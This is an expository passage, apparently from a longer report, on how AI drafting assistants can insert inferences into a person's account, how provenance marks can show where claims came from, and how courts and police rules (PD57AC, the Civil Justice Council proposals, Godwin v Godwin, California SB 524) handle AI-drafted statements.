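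The models mostly kept the hedges. A planted diagnosis became a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of the comparisons, far below the rates at which models dropped hedges in the experiment by Du and colleagues. The instructions to keep every hedge may have helped, as may the use of newer models. A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses were real overcalls and that most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 had carried over, and the doctor expected five of those to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers had deliberately filled half the sample with diagnoses that carried over, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls carry over.

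The study also separated the effect of a model's wording from the effect of the content it adds. After a model reworded clinicians' notes, later summaries matched the clinicians' own summaries about as well as before, but the match got slightly worse when a model instead added its own summaries of earlier notes.

The chest-pain draft states angina as a fact, and this experiment did not test diagnoses stated that way. A later reader would probably repeat a firm diagnosis at least as often as one described as possible. Human readers may be more sceptical than Gemma, especially if they can examine the patient.

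### Whether experts catch what a model added

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which doctors, judges or caseworkers sort the claims in an AI-assisted draft by source, or any that tests whether experts notice a model's inference planted in a person's statement. The existing evidence covers two easier tasks, recognising AI-written text and correcting errors.

Experts vary widely in how well they recognise AI text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, 45 mental health clinicians could not tell a model's advice from an expert's. Physicists did better in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), where reviewers recognised between 72%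 and 84% of AI-written research proposals, depending on the model. They noticed missing citations, unrealistic timelines and text that looked "too clean". A short message from a patient has no citations or timelines to check. An expert who recognises the assistant's style learns only that an AI probably wrote the text, as a detector would report.

The closest experiment on errors is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Twenty primary care doctors saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained planted errors, either factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty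 replies unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

The study included only twenty doctors, all from one hospital system, and they were checking replies written in their own name, not reading a patient's statement. Still, they let most of the planted errors through even though they had the patient's message in front of them. A doctor who gets the chest-pain draft has no original to compare it with, and its inferences may be correct, so there may be no errors to catch.

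A plausible suggestion can also change how experts read evidence they can see for themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These radiologists believed the suggestions came from a machine, whereas "exertional angina" in a patient's message looks like something the patient already knows. A doctor could trust the term more if it sounds like an earlier diagnosis, or less because doctors are used to patients getting diagnoses wrong.

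Human review works much better when the reviewer has something to compare the text with. In a study cited in the review *For the record*, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who check such notes can usually listen to the recording or remember what they said. But *For the record* warns that omissions are harder to catch than mistakes, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. For example, nothing in the chest-pain draft shows that the words "a tight feeling in my chest" are missing.

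## Ways to mark where each statement came from

A *provenance mark* is anything in a draft, or attached to it, that shows where a claim came from. In the chest-pain example, a mark could show the doctor that the assistant suggested "angina" and that the user reported only a tight feeling. The six main ways to provide such marks range from adding a few words to a sentence to keeping a full record of how the document was produced, and all of them can fail.

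### Attribution and separate sections

*Attribution* is wording that shows whose claim something is. In a first-person letter, an assistant needs to attribute only what it added:

> I've had a tight feeling in my chest, maybe since spring, and mostly on the stairs, I think. The AI assistant that helped me write this suggested it could be angina. My father had something with his heart. I stopped taking the water tablets because they made me dizzy. The assistant suggested that the tablets were furosemide and that my blood pressure was dropping when I stood up.

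This version leaves out "March" and "coronary artery disease", because the user's vague words are more useful to a doctor than a guess. At 67 words, it is still longer than the original draft (20 words) and the account (33 words). Attribution also fails if the model doesn't detect its own inferences. A model that treats "furosemide" as another name for water tablets will write "I stopped furosemide", and the doctor will read that as the user's claim.

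The assistant could instead put the two kinds of claim under separate headings:

> **What I can tell you**
> I've had tightness in my chest, maybe since spring and mostly on the stairs, I think. My father had a heart problem. I stopped my water tablets because they made me dizzy.
>
> **What the AI assistant suggested**
> The tightness could be angina. The tablets may have been furosemide. The dizziness may have come from a fall in blood pressure on standing.

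A doctor in a hurry can read the first part and ignore the second, but a misplaced claim does more harm here than in an ordinary draft. If the model put "since March" in the first part, readers would wrongly assume from the heading that the user gave that date. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake by recording patients' reports as examination findings, although clinical notes have a separate place for each.

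### Links from the draft to the account

Links let a reader jump from a phrase in the draft to the source passage that supports it. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) adds such links to AI summaries of patients' medical notes. The summary and the note appear side by side, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage in the note. A phrase without a link stays plain, so a reader may suspect that nothing in the note supports it.

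A language model created these links. Clinicians checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 with a slight change in meaning, and 12 wrong. In one of the 18, the note said "rhinopharyngitis" and the summary said "sore throat and cough", which often but not always accompany it. Checking one summary of about 150 words, including its links, typically took an expert 10 to 25 minutes, far longer than a doctor can spend on a patient's message.

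In the chest-pain draft, "furosemide" would link to "the water tablets" and "since March" to "maybe since spring". A doctor who follows the links will see how the draft differs from the account, but one who notices only that every phrase has a link could conclude that the account supports the whole draft. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) therefore proposes showing readers what kind of support a source gives, not just whether it gives any. With labels such as "quoted", "reworded" and "inferred", the doctor would see "inferred" beside "furosemide" without opening the link.

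### Symbolic references

A *symbolic reference* is a pointer that the model writes in place of the user's words, and that software later replaces with the words themselves. For the chest-pain example, it could work like this:

1. Software stores passages of the account under labels, such as {tablets} for "the water tablets" and {start} for "maybe since spring".
2. The model writes, "I've had {feeling}, {start}, {place}. My father had {illness}. I stopped {tablets} because {reason}."
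3. Software fills in the labels and records which characters of the draft it inserted.

> I've had a tight feeling in my chest, maybe since spring, mostly on the stairs I think. My father had something with his heart. I stopped the water tablets because they made me dizzy.

The model never writes the name of the drug, so it can't change "the water tablets" to "furosemide". With an account this short, the result is almost identical to what the user typed. The method is more useful when someone types two rambling pages and the assistant has to select and order the material.

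In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues called the technique SymGen and tested it mainly on already labeled data, such as basketball statistics. They judged more than 99% of the references in a set of game summaries correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program that searched the finished summaries for matching values was right only 35% and 46% of the time, respectively. Two statistics can have the same value, so matching values doesn't always identify the one the writer meant.

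The method has drawbacks. In some tests, up to 4% of the texts contained a pointer that the software couldn't fill. A user's account doesn't come with labels, so a program has to divide it up first. The inserted words also have to fit the grammar around them. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) handles the grammar with fixed rules. Its model writes placeholders, and a separate program inserts the names with the right endings, so "Fehling" becomes "Fehlings" where German requires it. The program also records the exact position of each name.

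A model that quotes the user may change the words. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, had several models extract parents' concerns from ten invented interviews and give a quotation in the parent's own words for each concern. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 40.6% of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's matched the interview word for word, compared with 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Ignoring punctuation raised both of the lower figures to 59.4%. The prompt did not demand exact copying, so a stricter one would probably have helped, but software can insert or check quotations without relying on the prompt. *MAPLE* (2026), which covers summaries of medical papers, requires every phrase that a summary cites to appear word for word in the source.

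The text around the pointers can still be wrong. If the model writes "I am still taking {tablets}" or "My cardiologist was worried about {feeling}", the software will insert the user's exact words into a false sentence. Where the account has nothing to insert, the software can leave a blank for the user to fill, as *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

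### The attached account and the edit history

The assistant could also leave the draft unchanged and attach the account word for word. This takes very little software and lets the doctor see everything that drafting removed, including the tight feeling and the "maybe".

Attaching the user's own account gives experts more to read, and some will read only the polished version. Users may also object. People often ask for a polished version because they are embarrassed by their own, and the account can include things they would never send, such as a complaint about the doctor or an admission that a lawyer would keep confidential. If the user tidies up the account before attaching it, the expert can no longer rely on it as a record of what the user first said.

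An edit history stores each step instead. For one word in the chest-pain draft, it might contain the following:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The user types "the water tablets" |
| 10:03 | The assistant writes "furosemide" |
| 10:06 | The user changes "furosemide" to "indapamide" |
| 10:07 | The user sends the message |

Of the six methods, only this one records whether the user adopted a statement as well as where it came from. The change at 10:06 suggests that the user looked at the box. If the user had sent the message ten seconds after the draft appeared, a barrister could reasonably ask whether the user had read the draft. A complete history would have shown the judges in *R v FGD* what the complainant had typed to get the AI's documents.

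A chat history records who typed something, which is not always the person who supplied the fact. If someone reads "exertional angina" in one chat and types it into another, the second chat's history will show them as the source. Few experts would routinely read a history, so it is mainly useful in disputes.

### Marks made while writing and links found afterwards

With symbolic references, the software records the source of words as it writes the document. It has a record that "the water tablets" came from the account because it copied the words from there. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) describes a detailed record of this kind in a tool for building designs. For every value, the tool stores whether the author supplied it or the tool filled it in, and by which of four routes. It even distinguishes a default filled in for an omitted value from an identical value the author typed. A drafting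 assistant needs the same distinction for "furosemide", which could be the user's word or the model's guess.

Most links come from a second step, in which a program searches for a passage that seems to support a finished sentence. The system in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) uses fuzzy string matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text look, and shows users the strength of each match. On the chest-pain draft, this method would correctly find no match for "furosemide". It would also find none for "discontinued", although the user reported stopping the tablets, so a missing match could mean either an inference or a change of wording.

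Another option is to ask the model which passages it used. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested whether the answers to that question hold up. They were working with journalists who use language models to extract facts from police records on the use of force, such as the officers' names, and who often have to read dozens of pages to check one answer. Let T be the whole text, Q a question and L(T, Q) the model's answer. A selection P of sentences from T is *verifiable provenance* if the same model gives an equivalent answer from those sentences alone:

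L(P, Q) ≡ L(T, Q)

It is *minimal* if removing any one sentence from P changes the answer.

The researchers asked three models which sentences their answers were based on, using 2,500 questions about research papers, contracts and other documents. The chosen sentences reproduced the answer 65% of the time for gpt-4o-mini, 74% for gpt-4o and 53% for gemini-2-flash. The paper concludes that the chosen sentences fail this test roughly half the time, but these averages put the failure rate between 26% and 47%. The models are old, and newer ones may do better.

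The researchers' tool, BLIP, fixes this in two phases. It first looks for a small set of sentences that still produces the answer, for instance by ranking passages by relevance and testing them. It then removes sentences until dropping any other would change the answer. The simpler method of starting from the full text and removing one sentence at a time took more than two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens, and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP costs about as much as asking the question again. Its selections always reproduce the answer, although a language model decides whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. In a separate test, models were right about this roughly 94% of the time.

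This test shows which sentences are enough to produce a claim, but not whether they state it. Suppose BLIP prompts the assistant to name the drug the user stopped and gives it only "I stopped the water tablets because they made me dizzy." The assistant may well answer "furosemide" again, and BLIP would accept the sentence as verified provenance. The doctor would learn where the guess came from but would still need a label to know that it was a guess. Producing that label would require testing whether the sentence entails the claim, which BLIP doesn't do.

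*Beyond fabrication* (2026) also checks finished text, specifically the numbers in papers that AI research agents wrote. This approach works even on documents whose writers kept no record of where their statements came from. But the paper also points to an older tradition in database research, which holds that people can trust the derivation of a piece of data only if somebody recorded it. For drafting, recording is the better choice when possible, because the assistant has the user's account in front of it and doesn't need to reconstruct anything.

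### Claimed and authenticated provenance

A heading such as "In my own words" is useful only if the words below it really are the user's. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of provenance, and each has a counterpart in the chest-pain example:

| Kind | How the reader learns the origin | Chest-pain example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | The text asserts it | The message begins "In my own words" |
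| Role-based | The text arrives in a particular place | The words are in the symptoms box on the clinic's form |
| Authenticated | Someone establishes it outside the text | The assistant's provider confirms what the user typed |

Saying where a statement came from can change what a reader believes, even when nothing supports the claimed source. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers from a user. All nine accepted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. The user could not prove that a calculator was involved. These readers were models, but a doctor would also give more weight to "my cardiologist told me" than to "I believe".

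The paper's formal argument extends the result Schnell used for telling sources apart. If a writer can produce the same text whatever its true origin, the total variation distance between the two cases is zero, and a reader who has only the text can do no better than guess. The reader needs something the writer cannot produce, such as a code computed with a secret key and checked outside the text. Because a valid code is nearly impossible to forge, the distance rises to almost 1 and the reader's error falls to almost zero.

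A typed mark can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. A model can write "the patient reports" before its own inference for the same reason it wrote "furosemide". The clinic's symptoms box is no more reliable, since people can paste an assistant's draft into it.

A digital signature is one way to authenticate a document. The signer's software computes a code from the document and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single character makes the check fail. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, explains that a valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the content is true, so a reader's trust in the content depends on their trust in the signer. Without a signature, anyone can easily edit the data a file carries about its origin.

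If the assistant's provider signed the user's account of events, the draft and the record of where each word came from, a court could confirm that the provider received that account and produced that draft from it. The signature could not show whether the user's chest felt tight, or whether the user had copied the account from another chatbot. A log on the provider's own servers could show much the same as a signature, if the court trusts the provider and can obtain the log.

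Authentication is probably more than anyone needs for an ordinary message to a doctor. Most patients want the doctor to understand them correctly, and an accurate typed mark is enough for that. Authentication matters more in court or in an insurance claim, where someone could gain by passing off a model's inference as a memory.

### Whether readers use the marks

Even a correct mark helps only if it changes what the reader does. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues tested this in *PaperTrail* (2026) with 26 people in research roles at NASA. The participants edited AI-written texts about Mars exploration, using a chatbot that answered questions about four papers. The PaperTrail tool split the chatbot's answers into claims and showed which claims the papers supported and what the answers had left out. For comparison, each participant also used a version with ordinary source citations.

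| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the AI's text, where 1 means no edits | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own result, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the other two were not. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they left about as much of its text unchanged as before. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Some also described slow responses and a cluttered screen that showed "only a line or two at a time".

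The reliance score measures how much people changed but not whether they changed the right things, so someone who checked a paragraph and found it correct gets the same score as someone who never looked. The study is evidence that doubt alone doesn't make busy people edit more, but it is weaker evidence that marks can't improve decisions.

Kambhamettu and colleagues found that links from summaries to their source helped people a lot when they had to answer specific questions. Twenty people, many of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions about medical notes using summaries, some of which contained real errors by GPT-4. Some errors contradicted the note, while others were plausible additions that the note didn't state, much like model inferences. When the summaries had errors, people answered 12.5% of the questions correctly without links and 70% with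 them. When the summaries had no errors, the figures were 75% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found no such gain in accuracy. Sixty people looked for planted errors in basketball summaries and were equally likely to find them with or without SymGen's marks. The marks made them 20% faster and 5% more confident in their answers. These readers had the statistics and had been told directly to look for errors, so they could find them without marks if they took longer. The medical questions were harder for lay readers, who may not have known which passage of the note to compare.

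People who aren't told to check references rarely do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students judge answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but even then they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied with most of the systems, including some with poor references. The study was small and used 2025 chatbots, but experts report similar habits. In *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 surveyed peer reviewers said they don't thoroughly check references in the papers they review.

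A doctor with forty messages to answer resembles the NASA researchers more than the people with specific medical questions, at least until a decision depends on who diagnosed the angina. A mark the doctor sees while reading, such as "the assistant suggested", is therefore probably better than one that needs a click. But none of these studies tested attribution in the prose, and none used a person's own account of their experience.

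### Marks lost in copying

Drafts rarely stay where the assistant wrote them. The user pastes the text into a patient portal, and the doctor may copy a sentence of it into the medical record. Most marks don't survive this:

| Method | What remains after someone copies one sentence as plain text |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The attribution, if it is in that sentence |
| Separate sections | The claim, without its heading |
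| Links | The claim, without its link |
| Symbolic references | The user's exact words, with nothing to show that they are exact |
| Attached account | Nothing from the account |
| Edit history | Nothing from the history |

Attribution belongs in the same sentence as the claim, because a separate sentence can be lost in copying. If a note says "They were furosemide. This was the assistant's suggestion", someone may copy only the first sentence. "The assistant suggested that they were furosemide" avoids this. Rewriting is a greater danger than copying, since the models in Kwon's experiment often dropped even labelled doubts when they compressed notes.

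Signatures are also lost when text is pasted. Young and colleagues point out that signed data about a text's origin works only inside files that can hold it, such as Office documents and PDFs. A watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words, can survive pasting but is unreliable in short texts and after paraphrasing. It would also show only that a model wrote the passage, as an AI-text detector would.

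### Too many marks to read

A three-page witness statement could easily make two hundred claims, and if every one is marked, a reader will soon stop looking at the marks. Peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested that they check the citations that matter most to a paper and leave the rest to AI, although they had doubts about the AI's judgement. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing a simple cue first and the full evidence on request. A doctor could then open the evidence for "angina" without having to read the evidence for "March".

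The assistant could also mark only what it added. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* describes InkSync, an editing system that highlights text where a model seems to have introduced new information and asks the user to verify it. In a draft with 20 user-supplied facts and 5 inferences, the assistant would make 5 marks instead of 25.

Marking inferences can make the ones the software misses more misleading. If it marks four of the five, 20 of the 21 unmarked claims are the user's own, or about 95%, compared with 80% of all the claims in the draft. A reader would be right to trust unmarked claims more than before, but would also extend that trust to the missed inference. This matters little if that inference is the month, but if it is "angina", the doctor could be worse off than with no marks at all.

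## Professional rules for keeping account and inference apart

Several professions require writers to separate what a person observed from what someone concluded. These rules predate language models, and some would have prohibited the chest-pain draft as written.

### Courts, clinics and intelligence agencies

In English civil courts, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* requires a person who swears an affidavit to indicate which statements come from their own knowledge and which are "matters of information or belief", and to give a source for the latter. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Witness statement working group Final Report* (2019) describes the matching rule for ordinary witness statements, which should also be in the witness's own words "if practicable".

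Suppose the user in the chest-pain example becomes a witness in a dispute with an insurer. The user can describe from their own knowledge the tight feeling and how they stopped taking the tablets. If they learned about their father's heart from their mother, the statement has to name her as the source, and if "furosemide" came from the assistant, it has to name the assistant. Writing "I discontinued furosemide" would break the rule even if the tablets were furosemide, because it presents information from the assistant as the witness's own knowledge.

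Doctors separate the same things by place. Many clinical notes follow a format that the American physician Lawrence Weed developed in the 1960s, known as SOAP after its four headings:

| Heading | What belongs there | In the chest-pain example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports | Tightness on the stairs, maybe since spring; dizziness on the water tablets |
| Objective | What the clinician sees or measures | Blood pressure lying down and standing, once someone takes it |
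| Assessment | What the clinician concludes | Possible angina |
| Plan | What happens next | An examination, a heart tracing, a look at the tablet box |

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and analysts must state it when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap. A judgement is a conclusion drawn from the information, the analysis and the assumptions. By these definitions, "furosemide" is an assumption and "angina" is a judgement.

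The directive also distinguishes probability from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while a confidence level describes how strong the basis for the estimate is. Analysts may not put both in the same sentence. An assistant could reasonably call angina likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it was based on only three sentences.

These rules depend on the writer being able to tell account from inference. A doctor normally remembers whether she measured a patient's blood pressure, but a language model has no such memory. Separate headings did not stop AI scribes from putting what patients reported under the wrong one.

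### The "own words" rule

English judges criticised other people's drafting of witness statements well before AI. Dolan and Hill cite a 2013 case, *JD Wetherspoon v Harris*, in which Mr Justice Briggs found that a witness statement full of argument and commentary was an abuse and that the court should strike those parts out.

*Practice Direction 57AC* has set stricter rules since April 2021 for trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial, property and inheritance disputes. A statement must contain only facts the witness knows personally, and must list the documents the witness looked at in order to give that evidence. Attributing "furosemide" to an assistant would no longer be enough, and the witness would have to read the name on the box or leave it out.

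Under the draft appendix on best practice in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *CPR PD57AC Appendix Final Draft 2* (2020), witnesses should state in their own words how well they recall important disputed facts and whether documents have refreshed their memory. So if a user says "maybe since spring", their witness statement should keep that wording, including "maybe".

A lawyer may still write the statement. According to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the content must then come from the notes or record of an interview with the witness and must not go beyond them. The lawyer should avoid leading questions and must sign a certificate of compliance. The notes serve the same purpose as the account in the chest-pain example, because anyone who has them can check whether the witness gave a particular date. But the Council, which advises on the civil courts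 of England and Wales, warned that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers were required to keep those notes or a recording.

### The Civil Justice Council's declaration

In February 2026 the Council proposed that lawyers who prepare trial witness statements should have to declare that AI did not generate the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Each verb has a counterpart in the chest-pain example:

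| Verb | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Altering | Change "spring" to "March" |
| Embellishing | Add that the pain spreads to the left arm |
| Strengthening | Drop "maybe" |
| Diluting | Write "I felt that the tablets were making me dizzy" |
| Rephrasing | Change "stopped" to "discontinued" |

A ban on rephrasing makes sense as a precaution, because models often change how certain a claim sounds when they paraphrase it. It does seem harsh when the rewording is harmless, as with "discontinued".

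The Council treated software that only corrects spelling or grammar as administrative, and Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* describes grammar checking as exempt from the proposed declaration. That exemption is risky because a model asked only to correct grammar can also change what a text claims. A lawyer who missed such a change could honestly sign a false declaration.

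The proposal left out litigants in person, the English courts' term for people who go to court without a lawyer. The Council's terms of reference covered only legal representatives, and later also experts. The Council also thought litigants in person especially hard to regulate, because AI can help them get access to justice and no professional body oversees them. It wrote that a declaration might alert the judge to possible errors, but that people might ignore the requirement. This leaves a large gap, because a chatbot may be the only source of advice some of these people have, as guidance for English judges acknowledges, and they have no lawyer to take notes of what they said before the drafting began.

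The Bar Council (2026), which represents barristers, objected that their professional standards were already robust enough. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* reports that some respondents feared AI would reshape or embellish evidence. It adds that the Civil Justice Council recognised many of the risks as old ones, which statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination already address. Those controls work less well here than against lying, because a witness who believes that "since March" is their own memory will sign it sincerely and repeat it in cross-examination.

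Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* focuses more on enforcement. It questions whether courts can tell if a witness used AI, and how much, without an admission, a clear audit trail or some obvious sign. It also predicts side disputes over this. Better detectors have made it easier to tell whether a witness used AI, but they still can't show a judge which facts the assistant changed.

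Doughty Street Chambers also sets out the case for allowing more help. Word processors already suggest phrases, and lawyers already help clients with their statements. AI could help people with learning difficulties or little education explain what happened, since a witness's own words don't help a court that can't follow them.

The Council published its final report in late October 2026. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), witnesses themselves would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The working group stressed that it cared about the result of using AI, not the use itself. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* lists 15 recommendations. They have no force until the committee that writes the civil procedure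 rules adopts them. The Council still made no proposal for litigants in person, but recommended urgent work on guidance for them.

The new wording is looser about rephrasing, so replacing "stopped" with "discontinued" would probably be acceptable because the substance stays the same. But it is stricter about influence, because the declaration would also cover a user who picks up "exertional angina" from a chatbot and then writes the statement alone. Neither a detector nor a comparison of drafts would catch that case. The wording also leaves it unclear where influence starts. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could fall within the guidance.

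The Council wants inferences kept out of the evidence of witnesses of fact, but it would let experts include them if they are labelled. Experts could use AI-generated material, but if AI generated or influenced the substance of a report, they would have to explain this in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence.

### New South Wales and the United States

The Supreme Court of New South Wales already prohibits the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, also requires each document to state that nobody used AI for that purpose. The English proposal's list of verbs closely follows wording in this note. In exceptional cases the court can permit AI for an exhibit or annex, if the party explains in detail what it wants to do. The Australian ban and the English declaration have much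 the same effect on a witness, since a person who must declare that AI added nothing can't honestly sign if it did.

Some US courts allow generative AI but require disclosure. In the Northern District of Texas, a party who uses it to prepare a brief must say so on the first page. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, requires more in cases assigned to him. Since May 2025, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing, including a person without a lawyer, has had to name the tool, explain how they used it and identify precisely which portions contain AI-generated content.

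Of these rules, only Arteaga's order requires marks inside the document, and it covers complaints, in which people set out what happened to them. However, the marks show only which wording came from an AI. If an assistant rewrote a whole paragraph, the plaintiff would label all of it, and the judge still wouldn't know whether a date in it came from the plaintiff or the model.

### Godwin v Godwin

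Michael Godwin died in Leeds in November 2025, a month before his 96th birthday, and his sons disagreed about what to do with his body. William wanted a cremation in England, and Jason wanted a burial in France, where their father had lived for about 30 years. Neither had a lawyer. Klein (2026) decided the case, *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin*, in the High Court after a two-day hearing in April. By then the body had been in an undertaker's mortuary for nearly five months.

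The court had earlier ordered both sides to follow Practice Direction 57AC and warned that it might exclude a statement that broke the rules or give it less weight. Jason and his former wife, who gave evidence for him, disclosed in their statements that they had limited help with grammar, spelling and "presentation" from a "digital assistant", by which they meant ChatGPT. Each claimed to have written and uploaded a first draft, and said that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

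Judge Klein doubted this for several reasons. He saw no good reason for two sophisticated people to use ChatGPT when a word processor could check their spelling and the order had already explained how to structure a statement. He found "digital assistant" an odd phrase in spoken English, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied it or that Jason had chosen it to obscure what he had done. He also had not received the first drafts. Because he could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words, he approached both witnesses' evidence cautiously. He already had other reasons to be cautious about Jason's.

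The missing drafts are the strongest of these reasons. An unusual phrase is weak evidence, and a poor reason for using ChatGPT reveals little about what ChatGPT changed. With the first drafts, anyone could have used a word processor's comparison function to test the claim about added, removed and rearranged words in seconds. The court would also have needed some assurance that the drafts were genuine, because a witness could write a "first draft" afterwards. The original chat, with its uploaded files, would have been better evidence.

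Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) calls the reduced weight given to the witness statements "somewhat draconian", since nobody had really suggested that ChatGPT invented any facts and neither brother had a lawyer. It also sees little difference between help from ChatGPT and help from a solicitor. But under Practice Direction 57AC there is a difference, because a solicitor must work from the witness's own account and certify compliance. The criticism of the reduced weight is fairer, because the judge's caution applied to the statements as a whole, including any parts ChatGPT never touched. Still, a reader who knows only that an assistant was involved has no better option than to treat the whole document with caution.

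The AI issue may not have changed the result. The judge ordered a Christian funeral and burial in England, which neither brother had asked for. According to Mishcon de Reya, the judge relied on the father's recorded wishes, the risk of delay in France, and the likelihood that nobody would visit a grave there. The firm advises witnesses who use AI to keep their original drafts.

Questioning a witness afterwards is a poor substitute for seeing the drafts. In *AI in the family courts*, julia507 describes reports of a family case, *M v F*, in which lawyers questioned a witness at length about how AI had helped with a statement, but the judge was still not entirely clear about the process. The account is second-hand, but the difficulty is plausible because people easily forget which ideas came from a chatbot.

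### Police reports and missing drafts

The argument over AI drafts has gone furthest in American policing. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One. The program transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into the narrative part of a police report, with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer then edits the text and signs it.

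In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the model's drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into the report and closed the program, nobody could see what the model had written. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. It also meant that an officer questioned about a false sentence could blame the software without anyone being able to check. Axon's 2026 guide to Draft One describes a function for retaining drafts, so police departments can now keep them.

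Two states have legislated, in quite different ways:

| | Utah (SB 180, 2025) | California (SB 524, in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use on the report | Yes | Yes, naming the program |
| Officer certifies the report | Yes, that they checked its accuracy | Yes, that they reviewed it and the facts are true |
| Department keeps the first AI draft | Not required | Yes, for as long as it keeps the report |
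| Record of the source footage | Not required | Yes |

In California, a defence lawyer who obtains these records can compare the footage, the AI draft and the signed report. Differences between the footage and the draft show what the model added or left out, and differences between the draft and the signed report show what the officer corrected. If a knife appears only in the signed report, the officer added it, perhaps correctly, because a body camera misses much of what an officer sees. In Utah, the lawyer learns that AI was involved and that an officer vouches for the result.

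England and Wales had a relevant duty decades earlier. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires police to keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. Prosecutors must then give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution case or help the accused. The duty to keep drafts also covers a model's draft of a witness statement, such as those in the Hertfordshire trial, if an officer or the witness changed its content. For now, though, the national pause on AI-written court statements prevents most such drafts from being produced.

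Prosecutors can also impose a ban. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept reports written with AI.

### Ban, declare or keep the drafts

A reader who wants to know where one claim came from, such as "since March", gets very different help from these rules:

| Rule | What the reader can learn about "since March" |
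|---|---|
| Ban on AI content (New South Wales) | It is the witness's own, if the witness obeyed |
| Declaration that AI added nothing (Civil Justice Council) | It is the witness's own, if the witness noticed every change |
| Notice that AI helped (Utah) | Nothing |
| Notice that identifies AI passages (Judge Arteaga) | Whether AI wrote the passage, but not who supplied the date |
| Keeping the AI draft alone | Whether the date was already in the AI draft |
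| Keeping the account and the AI draft | Whether the person gave the date, and if not, whether the model added it |

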